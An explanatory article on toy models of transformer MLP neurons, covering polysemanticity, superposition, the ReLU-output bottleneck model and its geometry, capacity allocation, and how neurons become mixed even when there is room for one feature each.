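# Toy models of MLP neurons: what they explain and how far they carry over to large networks

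## What an MLP neuron is, and why researchers build toy models of it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token's list separately. The MLP layer's hidden units are its neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that their own lack of progress on these layers was a major weakness of the work.

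Many MLP neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what any one neuron is for. In a large network, researchers can't check an explanation of this behavior against the right answer, because nobody knows it. So they build toy models, which are networks small enough to work out on paper, and train them on artificial data whose structure they chose.

### One layer, one neuron

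The list of numbers that a transformer keeps for a token is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back to it. Write x for the stream's current value, a vector with d entries. An MLP layer with m neurons computes

y = W_out · ReLU(W_in x + b)

and adds y to the stream. The matrix W_in has one row per neuron, b holds one number per neuron (its bias), and W_out has one column per neuron. ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and the layer applies it to each entry on its own. Usually m is about four times d.

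Since ReLU never mixes entries, the expression splits into a sum with one term per neuron:

y = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_m v_m, where a_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is row i of W_in, v_i is column i of W_out, and the number a_i is the neuron's activation. The neuron measures how far the input points along w_i, then adds v_i, scaled by a_i, to the residual stream.

In a stream with three entries, a neuron might have w = (1, 0, 2), bias −1 and v = (0, 1, −0.5). If the stream holds (2, −1, 1), the neuron's reading is 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3. ReLU leaves 3 unchanged, so the neuron adds 3v = (0, 3, −1.5) and the stream becomes (2, 2, −0.5). If the stream holds (0, 4, 0), the reading is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron adds nothing. The input determines how much of v the neuron adds, but not the direction of v.

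*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the same arithmetic as a lookup, where the rows of W_in are keys that the input may match and the columns of W_out are the values that a match retrieves. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) points out that even a small language model, with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons each, produces 30,000 weighted value vectors for every token, only a few of which have high weights. Many current models use SwiGLU neurons, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues study in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). A SwiGLU neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the input. Most toy models use the simpler ReLU neuron.

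### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If n features have values f_1 to f_n and directions u_1 to u_n, the activation vector is approximately

h = f_1 u_1 + f_2 u_2 + … + f_n u_n

The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The assumption is only that the last step, from the feature's value to the activation vector, is linear. The value itself can depend on the input in a complicated, nonlinear way, as whether a text is French depends on its letters.

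Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Most of the work described here started with *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which considers three definitions. It loosely adopts the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. Toy models avoid this problem because each feature is one coordinate of the synthetic input.

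Most toy models also make their features sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. A feature is active, or nonzero, with probability p. If features are independent and p is 0.01, any given pair is active together on one input in 10,000. An arrangement that fails only when both features in a pair are active therefore fails very rarely, and much of what follows depends on this.

### Why the neuron axes are special

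The architecture gives no meaning to the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose we replace x with Rx, where R is any rotation and Rᵀ is its inverse. If we also replace W_in with W_in Rᵀ and W_out with R W_out, and make the matching change in every other layer, each neuron's total input stays the same. The network then computes the same function with different numbers in the stream.

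The same trick fails on the neurons because ReLU treats their axes differently from every other direction. Suppose two neurons have readings (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). If we rotate the readings by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and use the word "neuron" only for axes of this kind.

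There is some reason to expect features to line up with these axes. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) works through the smallest case, in which two neurons encode two independent quantities and, like ReLU neurons, cannot have negative activity. For a given amount of variation in the signal, total activity is lowest when each neuron encodes one of the quantities. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron represents, but it does not guarantee that features will line up with neurons.

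The claim about the residual stream needs a caveat, because trained streams do have unusual coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer of a model whose stream had 1,280. Yet when they randomly rotated the stream of a closely related model, its loss (the error that training reduces) barely changed, so the model did not need those axes. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each parameter's updates separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that training in rotated coordinates and rotating back yields the same model under plain gradient descent, but a different one under Adam.

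### Neurons that respond to several things

The best-known mixed neuron sits in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit there, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One might suspect some shared shape behind all three. To check, the researchers looked at images that a computer had adjusted step by step to excite the neuron as much as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. (Cammarata has since disputed the standard explanation of this neuron, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.)

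A neuron that responds to several features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons interfere with the most natural way to interpret a network, which is to label the neurons and follow the weights between them. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five features, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

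Language models seem to be worse in this respect. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2%) captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity, according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. These findings concern what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

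### Three ideas that are easy to merge

Polysemanticity is an observation about single neurons. Superposition is the claim that a whole layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Computation in superposition is the claim that the layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among the functions. People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, which causes confusion.

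A rotation shows the difference between polysemanticity and superposition. Store two features in two neurons, one each. Now turn the arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the activations are

neuron 1 = 0.71 f_1 − 0.71 f_2
neuron 2 = 0.71 f_1 + 0.71 f_2

Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two feature directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), are still perpendicular, so both features can be recovered even when both are active. Multiplying the sum of the activations by 0.71 gives f_1, and multiplying neuron 2's activation minus neuron 1's by 0.71 gives f_2. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for defining superposition by the angles between feature directions, which a rotation does not change.

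Neuron 1 is sometimes negative here, but ReLU can't output negative values. A large enough bias fixes this by keeping both neurons' inputs positive, where ReLU leaves them unchanged. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave one of their toy networks a bias on its hidden layer, training produced such a bias, and the neurons behaved linearly.

A plane has no room for three perpendicular directions, so adding a third feature forces at least two directions to overlap. If every u_i has length one, measuring h along u_i gives f_i plus a false signal, called interference, of (u_i · u_j) f_j from each other active feature j. No rotation removes this interference. Superposition also requires that the features be recoverable. The definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires that each feature's direction overlap with at least one other in the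 set and that a single decoder recover every feature's value to within a stated error.

Mixed neurons can arise without superposition in ways other than rotation. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a network that multiplies two numbers using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Its neurons respond to sums and differences of x and y, so they look mixed, though the problem has only two dimensions. Bricken and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which four equally likely, mutually exclusive features each call for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the network can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the network always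 splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The polysemanticity post acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration of mixing without superposition in a real model, and suggests that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the mixing seen in practice. Still, a mixed neuron on its own is weak evidence of superposition.

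Storing features is also different from computing with them. A layer may hold the values of many sparse yes-or-no features without holding whether two of them are both on, which takes a further nonlinear step to compute. This distinction matters in current disputes. For example, Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the neurons. That position makes sense only if not all mixing of features is the same phenomenon.

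### Derive, train, compare

In this method, researchers choose a task with known features, derive by hand a set of weights that solves it, and train a network on the same task. They then compare the trained weights with the derived ones and interfere with the network to see whether it fails as the derivation predicts. *Zoom In* used a similar method earlier. Olah and colleagues set every weight of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves, and the result behaved much like the original. However, they had to infer the features from the network instead of knowing them in advance.

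Elhage, Hume and colleagues give a simple example with features they chose. The task is to output the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, one for each sign. With three features and six neurons, training found this solution. Comparing the trained weights with the solution takes some care, because neurons have no fixed order and because doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged. The solution also makes it easy to design an intervention. Ablating (switching off) the neuron that computes ReLU(−x) for one feature should make the network fail only on negative values of that feature.

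At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons can handle only 20 of the 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, training produced neurons that were each used for several features, and it was no longer obvious how to derive the solution by hand. The researchers traced the main pattern in one network with only a little of this sharing, but that pattern left a few weights unexplained.

It helps to decide in advance what counts as success. The most direct standard is whether the derivation predicts the trained weights, and in how many training runs. For some of their smallest networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained 1,000 copies and showed the one with the lowest loss. This is a fair way to find the best solution, but a derivation that matches that copy may not describe the typical run.

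A tougher standard is whether a simplified description of the network recovers the loss. Researchers can replace the trained weights with the few numbers that matter according to the explanation, run the network again, and measure how much worse it gets. The result needs a baseline, such as a network that handles m of the features perfectly and ignores the rest. Testing an explanation should also include interventions, because a network may not use all the information that can be read from it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random, untrained layers already allow a readout of whether any two given inputs are both on, so a successful readout is little evidence of what training built.

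The last standard is whether the mechanism appears in large models, and toy models cannot settle that by themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One reason for caution is that most toy models use independent features, whereas features in real text occur in groups. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia text. Overlap between the representations of related words would have been noise if the features were independent, but here it helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" when "December" was present.

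## Storing five features in two dimensions

A small network can store five features in two dimensions and usually read them back, provided each feature is rare. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a network they built, and much of the later mathematics of superposition starts from that network.

### The network and its data

Each input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is independently zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Each feature also has an importance I_i, which weights its error in the loss.

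The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction u_i of feature i. Because the second step reuses W, the network reads feature i by measuring h along u_i, which gives x_i |u_i|² plus interference from the other active features. The bias b_i shifts this reading before it passes through the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

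L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The researchers also trained a linear version, which lacks the final ReLU. With five dimensions and 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before, the linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method of compression, would do much the same. The ReLU network also kept the top five when every feature was always active. But as the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, and the less important features overlapped first.

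### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. Take two equally important features and one dimension, so that h is a single number. One option is to give the first feature the whole dimension, with W = (1, 0), and always output the mean, p/2, for the second. The other is to share the dimension, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. Then h = x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are

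x′_1 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2)
x′_2 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal because the two features point in opposite directions. If the input is (0.6, 0), the readings are 0.6 and −0.6. ReLU sets the second to zero, so the output is exactly right. If the input is (0.8, 0.5), h is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is too low by 0.5 on both features. If the input is (0.5, 0.5), h is zero, the same as for (0, 0), so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

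When both features are active, each output misses by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6, so the two errors together average 1/3. This happens on a fraction p² of inputs. The expected losses are therefore

sharing the dimension: p²/3
keeping one feature: p/3 − p²/4

where the second line is the variance of the dropped feature. Sharing wins whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1 its loss is about a ninth of the alternative's. If both features are always active, its loss is four times as large.

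Without the ReLU, the input (0.6, 0) would come out as (0.6, −0.6), so even a single active feature would cause an error. With the best biases, a linear network with W = (1, −1) still has an expected loss of 2(p/3 − p²/4). This is twice the loss from keeping only one feature, at every p. Making features rarer doesn't help, because the harm from interference and the benefit of the extra feature shrink together. A different linear readout doesn't help either. For features that are either on or off, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear prediction from h explains half of each feature's variance, whatever p is. The ReLU readout explains about 99% of it at p = 0.01.

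The same arithmetic covers unequal importances. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance I. Sharing then costs (1 + I)p²/6, while dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing wins when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

which is 4/7 for equal importances but only 0.16 if the second feature matters a tenth as much. A minor feature has to be quite rare before it is worth letting it disturb a major one.

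Elhage and colleagues drew this kind of map, which they call a phase diagram, from the calculated losses of the candidate arrangements. They made a second map by training ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity, discarding the worst and averaging the rest. Both maps had a region where the second feature was missing, one where it shared the dimension and one where it had the dimension to itself. In both, the best arrangement changed abruptly at a boundary.

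The candidates do not cover every possible arrangement. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. When features are common and both matter, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 0.71 each, so that the network outputs the average of the two features for both. The expected loss is again p/3 − p²/4, which the W = (1, 0) arrangement can reach only with a bias. McGrath also found settings in which the loss has two separate minima, so training may end in the worse one and the experimental map may not show the best arrangement.

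### What the fifth feature costs

In two dimensions, two antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes can hold four features. No two of their directions form an acute angle, so a single active feature never causes a positive false reading, and ReLU removes all the negative ones. A fifth direction spoils this, because among any five directions in a plane some two are at most 72 degrees apart. (In m dimensions, the most directions that can avoid acute angles is 2m.)

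The most even arrangement of five is a regular pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five readings are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

ReLU removes the two negative readings but leaves the two at 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove those as well, but it would also reduce the true reading to 0.69. Making the directions longer restores strong values, but weak ones still come out too low or disappear, so the best bias is a compromise between removing false readings and preserving weak values.

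When features are so rare that two are almost never active together, nearly all of the pentagon's advantage depends on the negative bias. Storing four features as two antipodal pairs and dropping the fifth gives a loss of about 0.33p. A pentagon of unit-length directions with no bias gives a loss of 0.32p. With a bias of −0.27 and directions about 18% longer, the pentagon's loss falls to about 0.08p.

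When two features are active together, the accuracy of the output depends on whether they are neighbours. With unit-length directions and no bias, two neighbouring features at full strength each read 1.31 and the other three readings are negative, so the output is roughly right. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62.

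Arranging the five features in a pentagon doesn't help a linear readout. For any n unit-length directions in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least n(n − m)/m. For five features in two dimensions this minimum is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, a linear readout along the features' own directions has an expected error equal to this sum times the variance of one feature. The best linear readout reduces the error from 7.5 to 3 times that variance, the same as keeping two features and dropping the other three.

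### What training produced

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features, two dimensions and p = 0.05, and the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Because gradient descent worked poorly in two dimensions, they trained several networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. They then varied how often one feature was active. The other four directions moved away from it as it became more frequent and toward it as it became rarer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, so the change is discontinuous.

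A larger experiment used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, but the average number of dimensions per stored feature did not fall smoothly. It stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. To see what individual features were doing, the researchers defined the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |u_i|⁴ / Σ_j (u_i · u_j)²

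where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The trained features clustered at a handful of fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
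| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes fit inside a 30-dimensional space because each occupies a few dimensions perpendicular to all the rest, so features in different shapes cannot interfere with each other. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. The resemblance arises because, if every stored feature has unit length and there is no bias, minimising the loss on inputs with one active feature amounts to spreading points over a sphere, with a slightly unusual rule for how strongly they repel.

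In these networks, features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room and neighbouring directions if there isn't. If space is tighter still, the network stores only their sum. In one experiment, a network had to store three pairs of features in two dimensions, with both members of a pair always active together. When the pairs were rare, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the pairs became more common, the partners' directions gradually merged. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, which lets ReLU remove the interference between them.

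Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt that features share dimensions in networks of this kind. It is less clear whether the neat shapes matter in other networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their model. Two of them later found that the shapes are cleaner when more features must fit into the available dimensions and when training runs longer. The finding that I_i and p determine which features share dimensions seems far more likely to generalise than the polyhedra do.

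### Dividing up a limited budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the fractions in the table as shares of a limited resource. They call D_i a feature's capacity, C_i. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m. A network therefore has m dimensions to divide among its features, and the question is which division gives the lowest loss.

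When capacity is divided optimally, every feature with a fractional share gains equally from a little more capacity. Otherwise, moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss. A feature that would gain more than this even with a full dimension keeps the full dimension, and one that would gain less even from its first small amount of capacity gets none. Diminishing returns as a feature's share grows favor spreading capacity across features, while increasing returns favor giving each feature a full dimension or none.

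To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues used a different network that they could solve exactly. The target is a single number, the weighted sum of squares Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and it outputs the total plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If K is their kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴, the expected loss with the best bias is

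(K − 1) Σ (|u_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ (u_i · u_j)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first term penalises getting a feature's own contribution wrong. The second penalises products such as x_1 x_2, which the target does not contain but overlapping directions introduce. Kurtosis is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large, as a sparse feature is. A high K makes the first term count for more, so overlap becomes relatively cheap.

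With each direction at its best length, the benefit of a little more capacity for feature i is

2 [ (K − 1) v_i / ((K − 3) C_i + 2) ]²

The threshold comes from the factor K − 3. When K is above 3, the denominator grows with C_i, so returns diminish and fractional shares can be optimal. When K is below 3, returns increase, and the m most important features get one dimension each. At exactly 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, a feature's returns do not depend on its share.

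For a feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero, K = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.01, K is 180, and features whose importances differ by a factor of almost 90 can all have fractional shares at once. The 0.6 here and the 4/7 in the two-feature calculation come from different losses and different inputs, so their closeness doesn't show that they are related. The kurtosis threshold has been shown only for the quadratic network, and its derivation does not extend to the ReLU-output model.

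The two models also divide capacity differently. With six features and three dimensions, a feature's capacity stays near 1/2, as in an antipodal pair, across a large region of the ReLU-output model's phase diagram. In the quadratic model, capacity changes steadily with importance. Scherlis and colleagues connect this to geometry by proving that whenever a network uses all its capacity, its features fall into mutually perpendicular blocks, with the directions inside each block balanced evenly across its dimensions. The ReLU-output model forms many small blocks, such as pairs and pentagons, whereas the quadratic model puts all its partly represented features into one large block. Small blocks are much easier to interpret because a suitable rotation leaves only a few features on each axis. How badly features mix therefore depends on the task and the activation function as well as the shortage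 of dimensions.

Trained toy networks appear to use nearly the whole budget. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 ReLU-output networks with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and a wide range of sparsity, and the capacities added up to approximately m throughout. They also prove that using the full budget forces features into perpendicular, evenly balanced groups. This is close to the 2022 theorem, so the paper mainly adds evidence that training reaches this condition and a way to identify some of the shapes from the eigenvalues of matrices built from W. The theorem covers every shape in the table but does not predict which one will appear. For example, five directions in a plane can be balanced without forming a regular pentagon. The networks with the sparsest features departed slightly from the rule, and nobody has yet checked it outside toy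 models.

### How many features fit

Capacity describes how directions overlap, but it doesn't determine whether a later layer can read the features. To address that question, Elhage and colleagues used a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k of n features are active, a number of dimensions m proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover all their values exactly, given suitable directions. For fixed k, n can therefore grow exponentially with m. In the toy model, though, each feature is active with probability p, so k is about pn and grows with n. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to m, with more features per dimension as features become rarer.

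The recovery method behind that result solves an optimisation problem for every input, searching for the feature values with the smallest total size that could have produced h. The next layer of a network only takes weighted sums and applies a simple function to each. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions needed for a single linear map to recover every feature to within a fixed error, on every input with at most k active features. About k² log n dimensions suffice, and for large n at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed, whereas the optimisation method would need only about twice as many.

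A simple construction gives the sufficient width. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features together cause an error below ε, and random directions achieve overlaps that small once m is around k² log n. The harder part of the proof shows that no other choice of directions does much better, even when the readout directions differ from the storage directions. Each feature's readout direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' storage directions, but the storage directions may overlap heavily with each other. This corrects the earlier assumption that the next layer can easily read any features stored as directions.

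Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each readout hardly changes the bound. Their bound covers every permitted input, including the rare ones on which all the interference adds up, while the loss in the toy model is an average. This difference explains why an activation function matters so little here, although the ReLU was decisive in the two-feature example.

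Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, measured this gap for the ReLU-output model. They simplified the features to on or off and asked when the outputs above zero are exactly the features that are on. For well-spread directions and random inputs, the network can handle on the order of m/log n active features. If it must succeed on every input, the number drops to order √m.

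Their example of 50 features in 25 dimensions illustrates the gap. Every pair of directions overlaps by exactly 1/7, positively or negatively. When three features are on, an absent feature reads at most 3/7 and a present feature reads at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a single bias separates present from absent features on every input. When four are on, the two limits meet at 4/7 and some inputs fail. However, the paper also gives an input with six features on that the same network recovers correctly. For random inputs, Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a bias that is the same small negative number for every feature whenever the directions are balanced and sum to zero. This bias is halfway between the typical readings of an absent and a present feature, and it resembles the biases that training produces.

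*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares linear and thresholded readouts on the same random inputs, where k of n = m² features are active and each feature has a random direction in m dimensions. Marking a feature as active when its reading exceeds 1/2 almost certainly recovers the whole active set, for k up to order m/log m and large enough m. Any linear readout that returns a lone active feature at full strength has an average squared error of at least about k/(2m) per feature. With 1,000 dimensions, a million features and ten of them active, that is only 0.005 per feature, but it adds up to about 5,000 across the million, compared with a total of 10 for the true signal. Exact recovery and average error are different criteria, but the example shows why a layer that removes small false readings can use a representation too crowded for a linear layer.

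### A bottleneck without neurons

These results concern how the ReLU-output model stores features in its hidden layer, h = Wx. This step is linear, so the m hidden dimensions have no activation function and are not neurons. As with the residual stream, rotating the hidden dimensions doesn't change the output. A pentagon can therefore sit at any angle, and that arbitrary angle determines which features each hidden coordinate responds to.

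An MLP layer has its nonlinear functions in the hidden layer, where they are scarce and where the computation happens. This toy model has them at the output, one for each of the n features, and uses them only to clean up its copy of the input, so it never has to produce anything new. The squaring neurons of Scherlis and colleagues do compute something, but the network adds their results into a single number, so it never has to keep the results for different features separate. To study neurons directly, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, which gives that layer a privileged basis.

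## Mixed neurons when there is room for one feature each

The version with real neurons differs from the bottleneck network by one function:

h = ReLU(Wx)
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With a ReLU on the hidden layer, rotating that layer changes the output. The ReLU also prevents one neuron from storing an antipodal pair of features, because a neuron with weights 1 and −1 outputs zero whenever only the second feature is active.

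Elhage and colleagues trained this network with ten features and five neurons, making each feature 25% less important than the one before. They examined the best of 1,000 runs at each level of sparsity. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, neurons represented more features each, and some networks contained both single-feature and mixed neurons. The mixing was structured, with each feature typically corresponding to a particular set of neurons.

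The researchers pointed out a serious weakness of this network. It only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU never helps, and training will use a hidden bias to get around the ReLU. Removing the bias doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network with enough features can simulate a bias by averaging over many of them. This is one reason they kept the network so small. The weakness also led them to the absolute-value task, which a network cannot do without its hidden ReLU.

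In the absolute-value networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, intermediate levels of sparsity produced many pure neurons and a few highly mixed ones. The neurons for the most important features tended to be pure. Many others had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, so a researcher who looks only at those will mistake it for a pure neuron. Elhage and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had found the same pattern in language models.

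In the runs that produced mixed neurons, features outnumbered neurons. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues observe, the pigeonhole principle means that not every feature can then have its own neuron. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also become mixed in a network with at least as many neurons as features, so we can't infer a shortage of neurons from a mixed neuron.

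### How two features land on one neuron

Lecomte and colleagues call this *incidental polysemanticity* and derive it in a preliminary report of the same name. Their network is the bottleneck network without biases, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx), but with m at least as large as n. Every training input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute hidden activations, which is a standard way to make activations sparse. For a direction of a given length, this penalty is smallest when the direction lies along a neuron axis, so the axes matter even though the hidden layer has no ReLU.

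When only feature i is active, the hidden activations are simply its direction u_i. Writing u_ik for its weight on neuron k, the total loss is

L = Σ_i [ (1 − |u_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(u_i · u_j)² + λ Σ_k |u_ik| ]

The first term of the loss favours directions of length one, and the second penalises any two directions that form an acute angle. One good solution gives each feature its own neuron. Another puts two features on a single neuron as an antipodal pair, with weights 1 and −1, and has exactly the same loss. Training can reach either solution, depending on the random starting weights.

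To see how, ignore the second term for now. Apart from constant factors, gradient descent changes the size of each weight at the rate

(1 − |u_i|²) |u_ik| − λ

Growth is proportional to the weight's current size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |u_i|²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. The length of u_i changes slowly, staying close to the point where growth and penalty balance. There the threshold equals

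Σ_k u_ik² / Σ_k |u_ik|

which is an average of the weights' sizes that counts the larger ones more heavily.

For example, suppose a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 on three neurons. The threshold is 0.98/1.6, or about 0.61, so only the first weight grows. By the time the third weight reaches zero, the other two are about 0.93 and 0.37 and the threshold has risen to 0.77. The second weight then falls to zero too. The neuron with the largest starting weight is the only one left representing the feature, after a training time proportional to 1/λ.

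The second term represents interference between features. With enough neurons, random starting directions overlap only slightly, so the features barely affect each other at first. Interference matters once two features concentrate on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the directions overlap positively, and each feature shrinks the other's weight until at least one no longer uses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features stay on the neuron.

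For any given pair of features, the chance that their largest starting weights are on the same neuron is 1/m, and the chance that the signs are opposite is 1/2. The expected number of mixed neurons is therefore about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

With 256 features, the expected number of mixed neurons is about 64 in a layer of 256 neurons, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of mixed neurons fell in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, and the factor of 1/4 was also fairly accurate. By the same formula, the expected number would fall to one at 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

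### How much depends on the set-up

The theory behind the formula is incomplete. Lecomte and colleagues proved how quickly a feature concentrates on one neuron when there is no interference, but they explain what happens in a collision only informally.

A reader of the preliminary report objected that sharing a neuron carried no penalty because no two features were ever active together in the training data. The reader predicted that mixing would decline sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes coincided. The researchers agreed that the result depends on this assumption but argued that most unrelated features rarely coincide in practice. As a rough guide, in the two-feature calculation for the bottleneck network, sharing adds only about 1% as much loss as dropping one of the features when p = 0.01. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* similarly argues that, in training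 generally, the incentive to separate two features that rarely coincide is so weak that regularisation or the noise in gradient descent may overwhelm it.

L1 regularisation is also uncommon in large models. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* identifies noise in the neurons as another cause. In this network, noise can favour the neuron axes only if its distribution does. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron would not favour them, because its distribution is the same after any rotation.

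The biggest difference between this network and an MLP layer is that the network's hidden units can be negative. A ReLU neuron can't represent one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones, though a SwiGLU neuron could, because its activation can have either sign. Lecomte and colleagues also suggest that two features could share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and later layers use the context to tell them apart. They sketched a toy model of this case but did not work it out. The experiments therefore show that accidental mixing can happen, but they don't justify applying the n²/(4m) formula to a language model.

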